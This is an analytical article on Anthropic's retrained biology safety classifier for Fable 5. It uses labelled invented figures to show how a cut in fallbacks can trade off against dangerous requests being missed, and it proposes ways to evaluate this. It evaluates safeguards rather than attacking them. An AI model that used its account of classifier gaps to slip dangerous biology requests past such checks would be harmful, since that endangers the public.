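Anthropic illustrates the change with a diagram that orders requests from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right and shows the classifier's boundary moving right. That shift alone would represent a higher threshold. According to the caption, the classifier has also become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which would be an improvement in the ranking. The diagram can't show that improvement because it already places every request in the correct order.

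### What 85% fewer fallbacks can show

Anthropic measured the 85% drop in its own testing across its products, and the figure covers all biology fallbacks, mistaken or not. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, an Italian news report, instead presents it as a drop in blocked harmless questions.

The drop in fallbacks and the drop in false positives are close if few of the blocked requests deserved blocking. Suppose 5 in every 100 fallbacks at launch were requests Anthropic wanted to stop. The new version makes 15 fallbacks on the same requests, an 85% drop. If it still stops all five, false positives have fallen from 95 to 10, or by 89%. If it stops none of them, false positives have fallen from 95 to 15, or by 84%. Harmless users are much better off in both cases, even though in the second the classifier misses all five requests it should have stopped.

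A higher threshold, a better ranking and a narrower category could each produce the same cut. The invented figures below cover 10,000 biology requests, of which 8,700 are everyday questions, 1,250 are dual-use research and 50 are dangerous.

| Version | Everyday questions flagged | Dual-use requests flagged | Dangerous requests flagged | Total fallbacks | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
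| Launch | 7,700 | 1,250 | 50 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Launch scores, higher threshold | 700 | 620 | 30 | 1,350 | 20 |
| Retrained, better ranking | 102 | 1,200 | 48 | 1,350 | 2 |
| Retrained, category too narrow | 465 | 850 | 35 | 1,350 | 15 |

All three replacements cut fallbacks by exactly 85%. The higher threshold misses ten times as many dangerous requests as the retrained classifier with the better ranking. In the last row, the new rules exempt a whole branch of research that includes 400 dual-use requests and 15 dangerous ones. The classifier catches every request the new rules still cover, so a test scored against those rules would show no misses.

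Anthropic's description of the new classifier suggests that it ranks requests better than the launch version did. Anthropic expects health and school questions to get through while virology and toxicology stay blocked, and a higher threshold on the launch scores probably would not have produced that split. But the description covers only broad subjects, and the misses that matter would be a few requests within them.

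### Comparing two versions under one definition

Changing the definition also makes before-and-after figures hard to compare. Suppose the launch rules in the example covered all biology. Under those rules, the launch version made no false positives, and its only errors were the 1,000 everyday questions it let through. Under rules that cover only dual-use and dangerous requests, the better of the retrained versions made 102 false positives. When each version is scored by its own rules, false positives rise from 0 to 102, even though people with everyday questions get 7,598 fewer fallbacks.

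Anthropic's use of "false positive" varies. The August announcement counts harmless requests in the safety margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, defines them in a passage on cybersecurity as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the margin, since Anthropic blocks it on purpose. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures and doesn't specify which meaning applies.

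To compare the two versions, Anthropic could run both on the same set of requests, labeled under one definition by people who haven't seen either classifier's decisions. The main results would be the share of dangerous requests that each version misses and the share of everyday questions that it flags. Dual-use requests need a separate figure because they are where people are most likely to disagree about the definition. Dangerous requests are rare, so testers would have to collect or write most of them specially. They could also sample unflagged requests from real use, as with the harmful-text classifier.

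One more test would show whether the drop in fallbacks came from better ranking or only from a higher threshold. Anthropic could raise the launch version's threshold until it also made 85% fewer fallbacks, then count how many dangerous requests each version missed. In the example, the launch version would miss 20 and the better retrained version would miss 2. If the two counts were about equal, raising the threshold alone would have worked about as well as rewriting the category and retraining.

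The body of the August announcement gives neither a miss rate nor a false-positive rate for either version. The announcement uses the word "generally" without specifying how often the new classifier fails to flag requests that the rules cover. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1. The contents list of that model's system card includes a section on how well the cyber safeguards cover harmful requests, but no equivalent for biology. Anthropic may have good reasons not to reveal which dangerous requests get through, but a single miss rate for each version would reveal much less.

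Rerunning the independent test's 120 exam questions on the new classifier would be an easy way to measure the change in false positives on fixed questions under a fixed definition. It would not measure misses, because none of the questions is dangerous.

### Requests that the text can't sort

Better rules don't help when the same words can come from people with opposite aims. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask the same question about growing it. A classifier that sees only the text has to give both requests the same score, as the spam filter did with all 100 newsletters, so any threshold blocks both requests or neither.

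Anthropic's response is to check who is asking. Another of its help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, describes a programme that checks life-science organisations and gives verified ones access to its most capable models for internal research. Membership distinguishes some researchers from strangers who send identical text, which neither retraining nor a new threshold could do. Membership is still a proxy for good intentions, since a verified organisation can employ someone with bad ones. The programme also doesn't help students or independent researchers who have no organisation to apply through, and their questions about virology will continue to go to the weaker model.
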